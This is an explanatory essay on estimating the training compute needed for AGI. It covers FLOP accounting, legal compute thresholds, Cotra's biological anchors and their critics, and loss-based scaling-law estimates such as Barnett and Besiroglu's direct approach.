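# The compute threshold for AGI and its role in long-term limits on AI

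## What a compute threshold for AGI is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A compute threshold for AGI is an estimate of how much computation a developer must use to train a model that could set off the AGI transition. The transition is the period that begins when AI does enough human intellectual work, especially AI research, to change the pace of progress. Published estimates differ by a factor of ten billion or more.

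Forecasters use the threshold to judge when the transition might come. People who want to delay or prevent the transition need the threshold to know what to stay below. A control regime is a set of binding rules, with verification and enforcement, that keeps AI development below an agreed limit for years. Training compute is an obvious quantity to write into such rules. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that a developer can estimate it before training starts and that an outsider, such as a cloud provider, can check it. The compute thresholds already in law have a more modest purpose. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's provider must then run evaluations and report serious incidents, but may still train beyond the threshold.

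### Counting the operations

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model does well on the training data. For a language model, the data is mostly text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of FLOP performed per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

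Most estimates rest on a short formula. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) put the cost of training at about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, shows where the 6 comes from. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, a calculation of how each parameter should change to reduce the error. That costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so it adds 4. With N parameters and D training tokens, training compute C is therefore

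C ≈ 6 × N × D

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model whose parameters the Chinese company DeepSeek has published, makes a convenient example. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained it on 33 trillion tokens. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only a small part of the network, and just 49 billion parameters are active for any one token. Only those belong in the formula:

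6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 1.6 trillion parameters in the formula would give an answer more than thirty times too high. The true figure is probably a little above 9.7 × 10^24, because the formula leaves out attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. For the models in the GPT-3 paper, attention typically took less than a tenth of the total compute, but its share grows with the length of the text.

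Leading developers mostly keep N and D secret, so analysts estimate compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* assumes Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, or $105 million at $1.50 an hour. If the hardware is secret too, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

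### Pretraining, post-training and inference

A developer uses compute on a model at several stages, and much of the later argument over thresholds depends on which stages to count. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Post-training then shapes what it can do, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that post-training teaches models skills such as solving science problems, writing code and acting as helpful assistants. In post-training, DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then trains a single model to imitate them all.

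Inference compute is the compute a finished model uses when it runs. Inference has no backward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, or roughly 10^11 FLOP per token for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At that rate, the model would have to process about 100 trillion tokens, three times its training text, to use as much compute as its pretraining did.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. The known scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its compute, dealt only with pretraining, and fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total. Downstream developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so nobody could keep a running total up to date. They granted that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. By contrast, the preamble to the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning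 and the generation of synthetic data.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have since weakened the case for leaving out post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. The two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, which is the average error in predicting unseen text, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A measure based only on pretraining would therefore rate the two models about the same.

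Inference compute can partly substitute for training compute. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller counterpart of V4-Pro, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain by the formula above, a quarter as much as V4-Pro. Given more compute for thinking, it performs comparably to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks, though it still trails on factual knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks, where a model must carry out many steps by itself. A finished model's training compute also excludes the compute used for experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the big companies use a great deal of compute to find out which training recipes work before they commit to a long run.

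### Why forecasters count in powers of ten

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90 percent interval, four- to sixfold), or about 10,000-fold in all. Epoch AI also found that the compute behind notable models of all kinds grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2022. On an ordinary chart of this growth, all but the last few models would appear close to zero. On a logarithmic scale, each step up is a tenfold increase, called an order of magnitude, and growth at a constant rate becomes a straight line. Fivefold a year is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so at that pace frontier training compute grows tenfold in about 17 months.

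Errors in compute estimates also grow in proportion to the estimate. An estimate that may be off by a factor of 2.2 is uncertain by about a third of an order of magnitude, whether the model is small or large. Similarly, under the scaling laws, a tenfold increase in compute shrinks the avoidable part of a model's prediction error by about the same proportion, regardless of the starting amount of compute.

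Money would make a poor unit because the price of compute changes so quickly. MIT FutureTech estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $105 million today but would have cost $12 billion on Titan, the leading supercomputer of 2012.

### Which event marks the transition

Some authors estimate the compute needed to automate AI research, others the compute needed to automate most remote work, and others the compute needed for explosive economic growth. With the algorithms held fixed, each threshold would probably be different.

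Automating AI research requires a fairly narrow set of skills, mainly writing code, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and a computer can check much of the work quickly. That suggests a comparatively low threshold. But the automation is gradual, which makes it hard to say when the event has happened, so a forecaster who chooses this event has to specify a degree, such as a doubling of the pace of research or the point at which human researchers add nothing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research AI itself performs. By the company's own figures, reported by EconoTimes in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven work used about 12 percent of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026. The effect on the pace of research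 is disputed. METR, an independent evaluator, attributes 80 percent of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more compute for experiments, and that this extra compute accounts for part of the acceleration.

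Remote work is any work a person can do entirely through a computer. To automate most of it, AI would have to handle accounting, contract law, design, difficult clients and projects that last for months. This range is much wider than that of AI research, and any weakness would leave some jobs unautomated, so the compute threshold should be higher for remote work than for AI research. But remote work could be automated first if good research judgment turns out to be harder to learn than most office work.

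Explosive growth usually means world output rising by about 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. Besides a capable model, this requires enormous numbers of chips to run it, robots or people to work in factories and on building sites, and changes to firms and laws. Either the model must be good enough to get around these constraints, which raises the compute threshold, or the growth comes years after the training run that made it possible.

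MIT FutureTech ties transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution, to growth of this sort. It argues that the leading companies can afford to reach such AI if it needs only a few orders of magnitude more compute, but not if it needs far more, because on present trends the cost of training a frontier model would exceed the output of the world economy by 2040. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the supply side. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. The leading developers can outgrow the rest of the industry for a few years by taking a larger share of the chips. After that, growing their compute fourfold a year would require total spending to more than double annually, which is feasible only if AI has already begun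 to speed up the economy. A threshold many orders of magnitude above present models is therefore out of reach for a long time unless weaker AI first produces some of that economic growth.

The three events also affect one another. If AI automates AI research, it will find better algorithms, and remote work and economic growth may then need less compute than anyone would have calculated beforehand.

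### A distribution with a date

Nobody has seen an AGI transition, so every estimate of the threshold rests on indirect evidence, such as the computing power of the brain or the trend in prediction error. These estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, so careful forecasters spread their probability over a wide range. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that the threshold lies below 10^27 FLOP, 50 percent that it lies below 10^29, and 90 percent that it lies below 10^33. The median, 10^29, is a fair summary of this forecast. The average is a poor one because the 10 percent chance of 10^33 or more raises it to at least 10^32, a thousand times the median.

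A forecaster can also update a distribution with experience. If developers pass 10^27 FLOP and no transition follows, the forecaster removes the 10 percent probability that lay below that level and rescales the rest. The chance that the threshold lies below 10^29 then drops from 50 percent to 44 percent. This update is valid only if the runs used algorithms at least as good as those the forecast assumed, and if people had time to put the resulting models to work.

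The algorithms matter because better ones get the same ability out of less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold every year. A threshold of 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms is then equivalent to one of 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP with 2026 algorithms. Someone who applied the 2020 figure to 2026 algorithms would overestimate the threshold by almost three orders of magnitude. Researchers often account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year. In the example, a 2026 run of 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP counts as 10^30 effective FLOP in 2020 terms.

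### Where current models stand

The two DeepSeek figures below come from the formula and cover pretraining only. The rest are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Power of ten | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 24.4 | Parameters and tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 25.0 | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 25.3 | Hardware and duration |
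| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 25.6 | Parameters and tokens |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 26.2 | Speculative |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 26.7 | Hardware and duration |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 26.7 | Largest known run |

xAI's Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It came out 23 months after GPT-4 and used 22 times the compute, a growth rate of almost exactly fivefold a year. If the largest training runs had kept growing at that rate, a developer would have finished one of nearly 10^28 FLOP by December 2026. No run of that size is publicly known. The largest known data center, with capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, would perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in a hundred days at 40 percent of peak speed, or about half the compute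 such a run would need.

Either growth has slowed or the big runs are secret, and outsiders cannot easily tell which because Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. One recent disclosure suggests that runs are smaller than many had assumed. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" means the company's largest models may have used more, and he guesses that its next big pretraining run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Such guesses are very uncertain. Nesov had estimated 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the first models of the Claude Opus 4 series, and he lowered that estimate after the disclosure.

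A model's place in the table is also a poor guide to its ability. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it, yet according to Transformer, evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was pretrained with less than half the compute used for GPT-4 three years earlier, yet DeepSeek judges that it trails the leading models by only three to six months on reasoning tests.

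## Estimates based on the human brain and evolution

When forecasters first tried to estimate the threshold, no AI came close to general intelligence, and the only working example was the human brain. Forecasters can derive estimates in FLOP from the brain's rate of computation, the years a person takes to learn a profession, and the hundreds of millions of years evolution took to produce people. They can then ask how much more or less a developer would need.

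The best-known estimate is Ajeya Cotra's. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, asked her for a report on when human-level AI would arrive (Alexander, *Biological Anchors*, 2022). In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra estimated how much compute a developer would need to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. She defined a transformative model as one that would speed up economic growth about tenfold.

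### From a brain to a training run

Cotra started with an estimate of the brain's speed from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, whose central figure is 10^15 FLOP/s. One of Carlsmith's methods counts the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and a signal crosses each one 0.1 to 1 times a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one crossing, the brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. On a logarithmic scale, 10^15 is the middle of that range.

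Cotra assumed that AI designs are less efficient than the brain, so she estimated that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's computation, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of thinking a person does in one second, however fast the hardware runs.

Cotra next estimated the model's size. In typical networks, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP every time the model runs, and a model working at human speed would run 0.1 to 10 times a second. A model that performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would therefore have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She settled on about 3 × 10^14, which is slightly below the number of synapses in the brain and almost 200 times the parameter count of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

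A larger model needs more training examples. Cotra estimated from existing models that the number needed is about 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters. For 3 × 10^14 parameters, that comes to 6.5 × 10^14 examples.

Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty was the length of each training example. She called this the effective horizon, meaning how much subjective time must pass before it is possible to tell whether one version of the model does better than another. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but it could be months or years for learning a profession. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and was still less useful than a person in almost every job, so Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She doubted that researchers could write such a learning method by hand. She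 thought they would more likely have to train a model to become a good learner, as evolution did by selecting among animals whose generations lasted months or years.

Multiplying the inputs gives the training compute, with F for the FLOP per subjective second and H for the horizon in seconds:

C = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

With a horizon of one year, or 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, the result is

10^16 × (3.2 × 10^7) × (6.5 × 10^14) ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP

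Cotra multiplied probability distributions rather than single values, and her median for this case was about 10^38. Training compute is proportional to the horizon, so shortening the horizon from a year to about nine hours reduces the compute by a factor of a thousand.

There are several ways to reduce the compute needed to train a model on long tasks. People can grade each step of a long project as it happens, or a model can learn short steps of reasoning and combine them. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. Cotra expected that a large enough model trained on increasingly long arithmetic problems would learn rules that work for numbers of any length. A model may also need far fewer examples to learn skills that play out slowly than to learn fast ones. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about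 20. It became so good at fast combat that its mediocre strategy hardly mattered.

### Six hypotheses and their weights

Cotra divided the range of horizons into short, medium and long, added three other biological comparisons, and gave each hypothesis a probability.

| Hypothesis | What sets the compute | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
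| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about 30 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, horizon of years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
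| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

The lifetime figure starts from 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds (about 32 years), which is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised it a thousandfold, to 10^27, because AI models need far more data than people do and because babies may be born with knowledge that a model has to learn. She still thought the hypothesis unlikely, because if it were true, a company could probably have trained a transformative model in 2020 for $30 million to $1 billion, and none had. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP, the compute used to train DeepMind's StarCraft-playing AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of values up to 10^27. These changes moved the lifetime median to about 10^28.

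Evolution searched over genomes, which are tiny compared with the brains they build. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes of information. If a developer could search over something equally compact, training would need far fewer examples, even with a horizon of years. To test this idea on a smaller problem, Cotra estimated that an ordinary network able to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person would cost about $200 million to train. If the network needed only as many parameters as a mouse's genome has bytes, it would cost two or three million dollars. Researchers had tried to build such fast learners and failed, which she took as substantial evidence against the hypothesis that developers could search over something so compact.

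For evolution, she multiplied the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by the computation per second of all the animals alive at a typical moment. Most of that computation came from about 10^21 nematodes (tiny worms) at 10,000 FLOP/s each, or 10^25 FLOP/s in total. The product is 10^41 FLOP.

The three hypotheses that require the least compute have a combined probability of 35 percent. Adding the medium-horizon hypothesis brings the total to 65 percent, so the median is roughly 10^35 FLOP. These weights are Cotra's judgments, and she says that other people's could reasonably differ. She gave an 80 percent chance that the long-horizon compute or less would be enough, but thought that a probability as low as one third could also be reasonable.

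### How far the inputs differ

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, accepts Carlsmith's method but chooses values near the bottom of each range. He assumes 10^14 synapses, 0.1 signals a second and 1 FLOP per signal, which give 10^13 FLOP/s. He would lower this further, perhaps a hundredfold, because reproducing what neurons compute should take much less compute than simulating the neurons. Similarly, a laptop needs far less compute to multiply two numbers directly than to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He calls 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and he gives a 75 percent chance that one gaming PC with this card could run a human-level AGI.

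At the high end, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They give an 80 percent chance that an AGI's compute requirement will be within four orders of magnitude of that. Cotra's 10^16 is at the bottom of their range. At 10^20 FLOP/s, one AGI would need about 250,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of peak speed.

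Cotra's formula almost doubles these disagreements, measured in orders of magnitude. A model that performs ten times as many FLOP/s also has ten times as many parameters and so needs more data, which raises the training compute by about 1.8 orders of magnitude. If the brain performs 10^14 FLOP/s, her medium-horizon median falls from 3 × 10^34 to about 5 × 10^32 FLOP. With the figure from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, it rises to about 10^44 FLOP. Changing only the estimate of the brain's speed therefore moves the result by almost twelve orders of magnitude.

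Byrnes would not use the formula. He expects AGI to come from new algorithms that resemble the brain's, and he points out that a person can become an engineer after only about twenty years of brain computation. At 10^14 FLOP/s, twenty years is 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than it took to train GPT-3. A thousand gaming GPUs could do that computation in nine days. If he is right, someone could eventually train an AGI on hardware that inspectors could not find.

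Byrnes acknowledges that researchers might never discover some principle that makes the brain efficient, and might compensate with enormous amounts of compute. Memory could also be a bottleneck. He first argued that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit on the card. In 2024 he raised that to 100 gigabytes after considering people who have memorized thousands of books, but he kept his headline probabilities. His estimate is for a mature technology, three years after researchers have learned how to build an AGI, so the first AGI could need far more compute.

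### What later models inherited

Other forecasts have used Cotra's distribution as an input. Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff uses a median of 10^36 FLOP. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which models how AI automation would affect the economy, sets the compute needed to automate every task at 10^36.5 FLOP, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41, and cites Cotra for both. Its central value is more than ten times the middle of her distribution. Automating every task is a demanding standard, which may justify some of the difference.

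However, the units do not quite match, because Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms, whereas GATE counts effective compute from a 2025 base. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year over those five years, 10^36.5 FLOP in Cotra's terms is only about 10^34 in GATE's. Epoch AI's explanation of the parameter does not include this correction.

GATE also uses biological estimates for other parameters. It bases the compute needed to run AI on the hardest tasks on Carlsmith's brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, raised by one to two orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also compares Cotra's 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime with Davidson's 10^36 FLOP for AGI to help judge how much more efficient algorithms could become. An error in the biological figures would therefore affect several parts of the model.

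It would also affect the near-term forecast, because GATE sets the start of further automation by counting back from the end point. With the default settings, AI can do 10 percent of tasks until effective compute reaches about 10^30.5 FLOP, after which the share grows. A 2026 model trained with 10^26 FLOP counts as roughly 10^27 in GATE's units, or 10^29.5 with the largest bonus GATE allows for extra inference. This would mean that AI has not automated any new tasks since the beginning of 2025. That is hard to believe when AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and it suggests that the inherited threshold is too high.

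### Whether the brain sets a bound

The human brain is proof that general intelligence is possible with the amount of computation it performs. In that sense, Carlsmith's figure is an upper limit on the compute needed to run the best possible algorithm, and 10^24 FLOP is a similar limit on the compute needed for learning, provided that the learner starts with what a baby has. But developers still have to find that algorithm, and nobody knows how much of human ability comes from the brain's inherited structure. A model that lacks this structure may need far more training than a child.

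The evolution estimate is meant to include the computation used by the search as well. Cotra gave a 90 percent chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough, partly because evolution was wasteful. Natural selection did not tune the size of animal populations to save computation, and animals often survived or died by luck. She also noted that AlphaStar's training used less computation than all living animals perform in one second, yet AlphaStar was far more capable than the first animals with neurons. Her total leaves out the chemistry inside cells and the evolution that came before neurons, and she kept the estimate high partly to allow for such omissions.

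The human brain does not set a lower limit on the compute needed for AGI. Evolution did not select people for chess, and a program with fewer than 50 million parameters can beat any person at it, while a honeybee has around a billion synapses. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who said in 2018 that doing science makes better use of the human brain than playing chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. Christiano thought a mind as smart as a crow, but designed for science, could conceivably outcompete people at it.

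In 2022 researchers found that, for a given compute budget, developers had been making models too large and training them on too little data. Correcting this reduces the compute needed to reach any given level of performance. But it raises the threshold in Cotra's method, which fixes the model's size in advance to match the brain, because a model of that size now needs more data.

### The estimates against the models of 2026

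Models trained with around 10^26 FLOP now do frontier research in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. In October, Anthropic published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about which problems are hard for computers. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. Neither company has said how much compute it used to train these models, but most estimates for known frontier models are between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP.

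Comparing such a model with Cotra's hypotheses requires converting its compute to 2020 terms. With efficiency growing threefold a year, 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020. That is above her lifetime median, but less than a hundredth of the short-horizon median and about a millionth of the middle of her distribution. Cotra pictured a transformative model as something like an automated scientist that could do the hardest parts of research. AI has begun to do some of those parts with far less compute than she expected a transformative model to need.

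The models are also much smaller than a human brain by her measure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses roughly 10^11 FLOP per token, or 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s at human reading speed (about five tokens a second). That is about half of what Cotra's method assigns to a mouse. The sizes of the leading closed models are secret, but even one that used a hundred times as much compute per token would fall well short of 10^15 FLOP/s. In 2020 Cotra wrote that her framework predicted models much less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees. If a mouse-sized network can do research in mathematics, the size of an animal's brain is a poor guide to which intellectual tasks a network of that size can learn.

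That comparison is for a single copy of the model. Ten thousand copies of a model like DeepSeek's, each working at human reading speed, would perform 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, more than Carlsmith's figure for a brain. Running many smaller models for a long time may provide some of the computation that Cotra expected from one large model.

Mathematics is also an unusually favorable case, because a computer can check proofs, which provides plenty of reliable feedback for training, and long arguments break up into short steps. Cotra expected short horizons to be enough under these conditions. Running a company or a decade-long research program offers much less of this feedback. The results in mathematics therefore make the long-horizon and evolution hypotheses less likely, but they do not show that 10^26 FLOP is enough for the transition. World economic growth has not risen tenfold, so the transition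 has not happened at this level of compute. By the rule Cotra applied in 2020, that counts against the hypotheses that require the least compute. The lifetime hypothesis had about half its probability below 10^28 FLOP and has lost most of that, unless the world needs more time to put the newest models to use.

Cotra's report implied that AGI would arrive in the 2050s, which now looks late, and forecasters disagree about which part of its method failed. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, mostly blames the assumed pace of algorithmic progress. The report assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Going from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to 10^35 takes almost 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. On this account, the report's compute threshold could be about right, and the world is approaching it sooner than the report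 assumed.

A reply on LessWrong, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, argues that Cotra's estimate of the compute requirement was itself seriously wrong, and that averaging could not have fixed it. Averaging helps when several methods measure the same thing with random errors, but Cotra's hypotheses are rival accounts of how intelligence arises. The reply treats the nematodes as a sign that at least one of these accounts was no longer relevant to the question. Alexander defends the estimate by arguing that the extreme hypotheses cancel out, since the forecast hardly changes if only a brain-sized network and a horizon of hours to days are kept. That holds for the median, but a safe limit has to account for the low end of the compute estimates, where the choice of hypotheses matters a great deal.

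The short-horizon hypothesis remains plausible, although Alexander also thinks that recent models rule it out because they can already do tasks that take people hours and the transition has not come. Cotra's horizon is the time between pieces of feedback in training, which can be much shorter than the tasks a trained model can do. A model that learned mainly by predicting the next word may work for hours if its skills carry over, and the success of models trained largely in this way is evidence for the hypothesis.

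By 2022, Cotra had also moved her median date for transformative AI earlier, to 2040, partly because she now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, since the automated researchers could then develop the rest. Automating AI research takes a smaller model than automating all of science. It also makes short-horizon training more plausible, because a model can do much of the work without learning new skills as fast as a person. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March 2026, she wrote that her software engineering forecasts from that January already felt "much too conservative".

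Some of her successors no longer base their estimates on biology. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still assumes a required amount of effective compute but estimates it from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete.

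## Estimates based on how well models predict text

Researchers can use language models to estimate the threshold without any comparison to animals. They can predict quite accurately how a model's pretraining loss will fall as its training compute grows. If they also knew the loss at which a model could set off the AGI transition, they could calculate the compute needed to reach it. In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to derive such a loss from theory. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one based on his company's experience.

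### What the loss measures

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example "I really like chocolate". The model's loss on the token "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that token after "I really like". A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69, and 10 percent gives 2.3. The average loss over all the tokens in a test text is the pretraining loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity.

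Predicting a text and compressing it are equivalent tasks, because a program that predicts a text well needs fewer bits to store it. Pachocki argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a very good compressor, and that most other methods only harness it. Good prediction requires more than knowing grammar, since a model has to follow a proof to predict its last line.

A model's loss is hard to interpret without knowing what text it was tested on. Computer code is more regular than ordinary web text, so the same model has a much lower loss on code. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, also affects the loss. If it cuts a text into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token goes up even though the model is no worse.

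### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates loss to the size of the run. In its simplest form, loss L falls as a power of compute C towards a floor E:

L = E + k / C^a

The floor exists because nobody could predict human writing perfectly. A letter may contain a phone number that the reader cannot guess. The rest of the loss, k / C^a, is avoidable, and more compute reduces it.

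The best-known version comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, which trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses to the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The second term is the error of a model that is too small, and the third is the error from too little data. A developer with a fixed budget of 6 × N × D operations does best by balancing the two. Working out the best balance for each budget gives loss as a function of compute alone:

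L ≈ 1.69 + 1,070 / C^0.154

The avoidable loss is 0.22 at 10^24 FLOP, 0.11 at 10^26, and 0.05 at 10^28. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the avoidable loss, so halving the loss takes roughly 90 times as much compute. These figures hold only for one kind of text and one generation of algorithms.

These formulas predict a model's loss but not its abilities, so estimating a compute threshold for AGI from them also requires a way to relate loss to ability.

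### The direct approach

Barnett and Besiroglu's "direct approach" links how well a model predicts text to what it can do, without needing a list of abilities. It is based on how much text a reader needs to see before they can tell a model's writing from a person's. If a model can write whole scientific papers that readers cannot tell from those of scientists, it can presumably do the intellectual work behind them.

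Imagine an ideal judge who knows how likely a human writer would be to produce each token, and also how likely the model would be. The judge starts with even odds and reads one token at a time. If a person was twice as likely as the model to write a particular token, the odds in favor of a person double. The floor E is the loss of a perfect predictor of human text, and the avoidable loss r is how much worse the model does. So when a person wrote the text, the logarithm of the odds grows by r per token on average, and after K tokens it is about r × K. A judge who wants odds of 10 to 1 has to read until this reaches 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10:

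K ≈ 2.3 / r

Human readers use the evidence far less efficiently, so Barnett and Besiroglu allowed for a slowdown. If people need s times as much text as the ideal judge, a model can pass as human over K tokens once its avoidable loss has fallen to

r = 2.3 × s / K

Inverting the scaling law then gives the compute:

C ≈ (1,070 / r)^6.5

Suppose that a scientific paper has 10,000 tokens and that readers need 50 times as much text as the ideal judge. The avoidable loss must then fall to 0.0115, about a tenth of its value at 10^26 FLOP, which would take about 2 × 10^32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since, reaching the same loss would take about 2.5 × 10^30 FLOP in 2026.

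Those inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration, and Barnett and Besiroglu used probability distributions instead. The estimate is very sensitive to them. Compute grows with the 6.5th power of the text length, so a text of 100,000 tokens, the length of a book, would take almost 10^39 FLOP. The 10,000-token paper would take about 10^43 FLOP with the ideal judge as reader. The scaling law is another source of error. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data and found a higher floor for the loss, 1.82, and a faster fall towards it. With their constants, the earlier estimate of 2 × 10^32 FLOP for the paper drops to about 10^30.

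Barnett and Besiroglu meant the result as an upper bound. A model can do a job well without writing like a human, and recognizing a model by phrases it often uses doesn't show whether its science is good. A published paper also leaves out months of failed attempts. To imitate the paper token by token, a model has to guess results that the scientists got from experiments, which is harder than doing the experiments.

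The slowdown factor makes the bound less secure. If the ideal judge cannot tell the model's papers from people's, the model's are almost exactly as good, but a human reader who needs 50 times as much evidence may overlook a subtle error that ruins the argument. The loss also describes how well a model continues text that people wrote, but when a model continues its own text, one early mistake can lead it into situations that its training data hardly covered.

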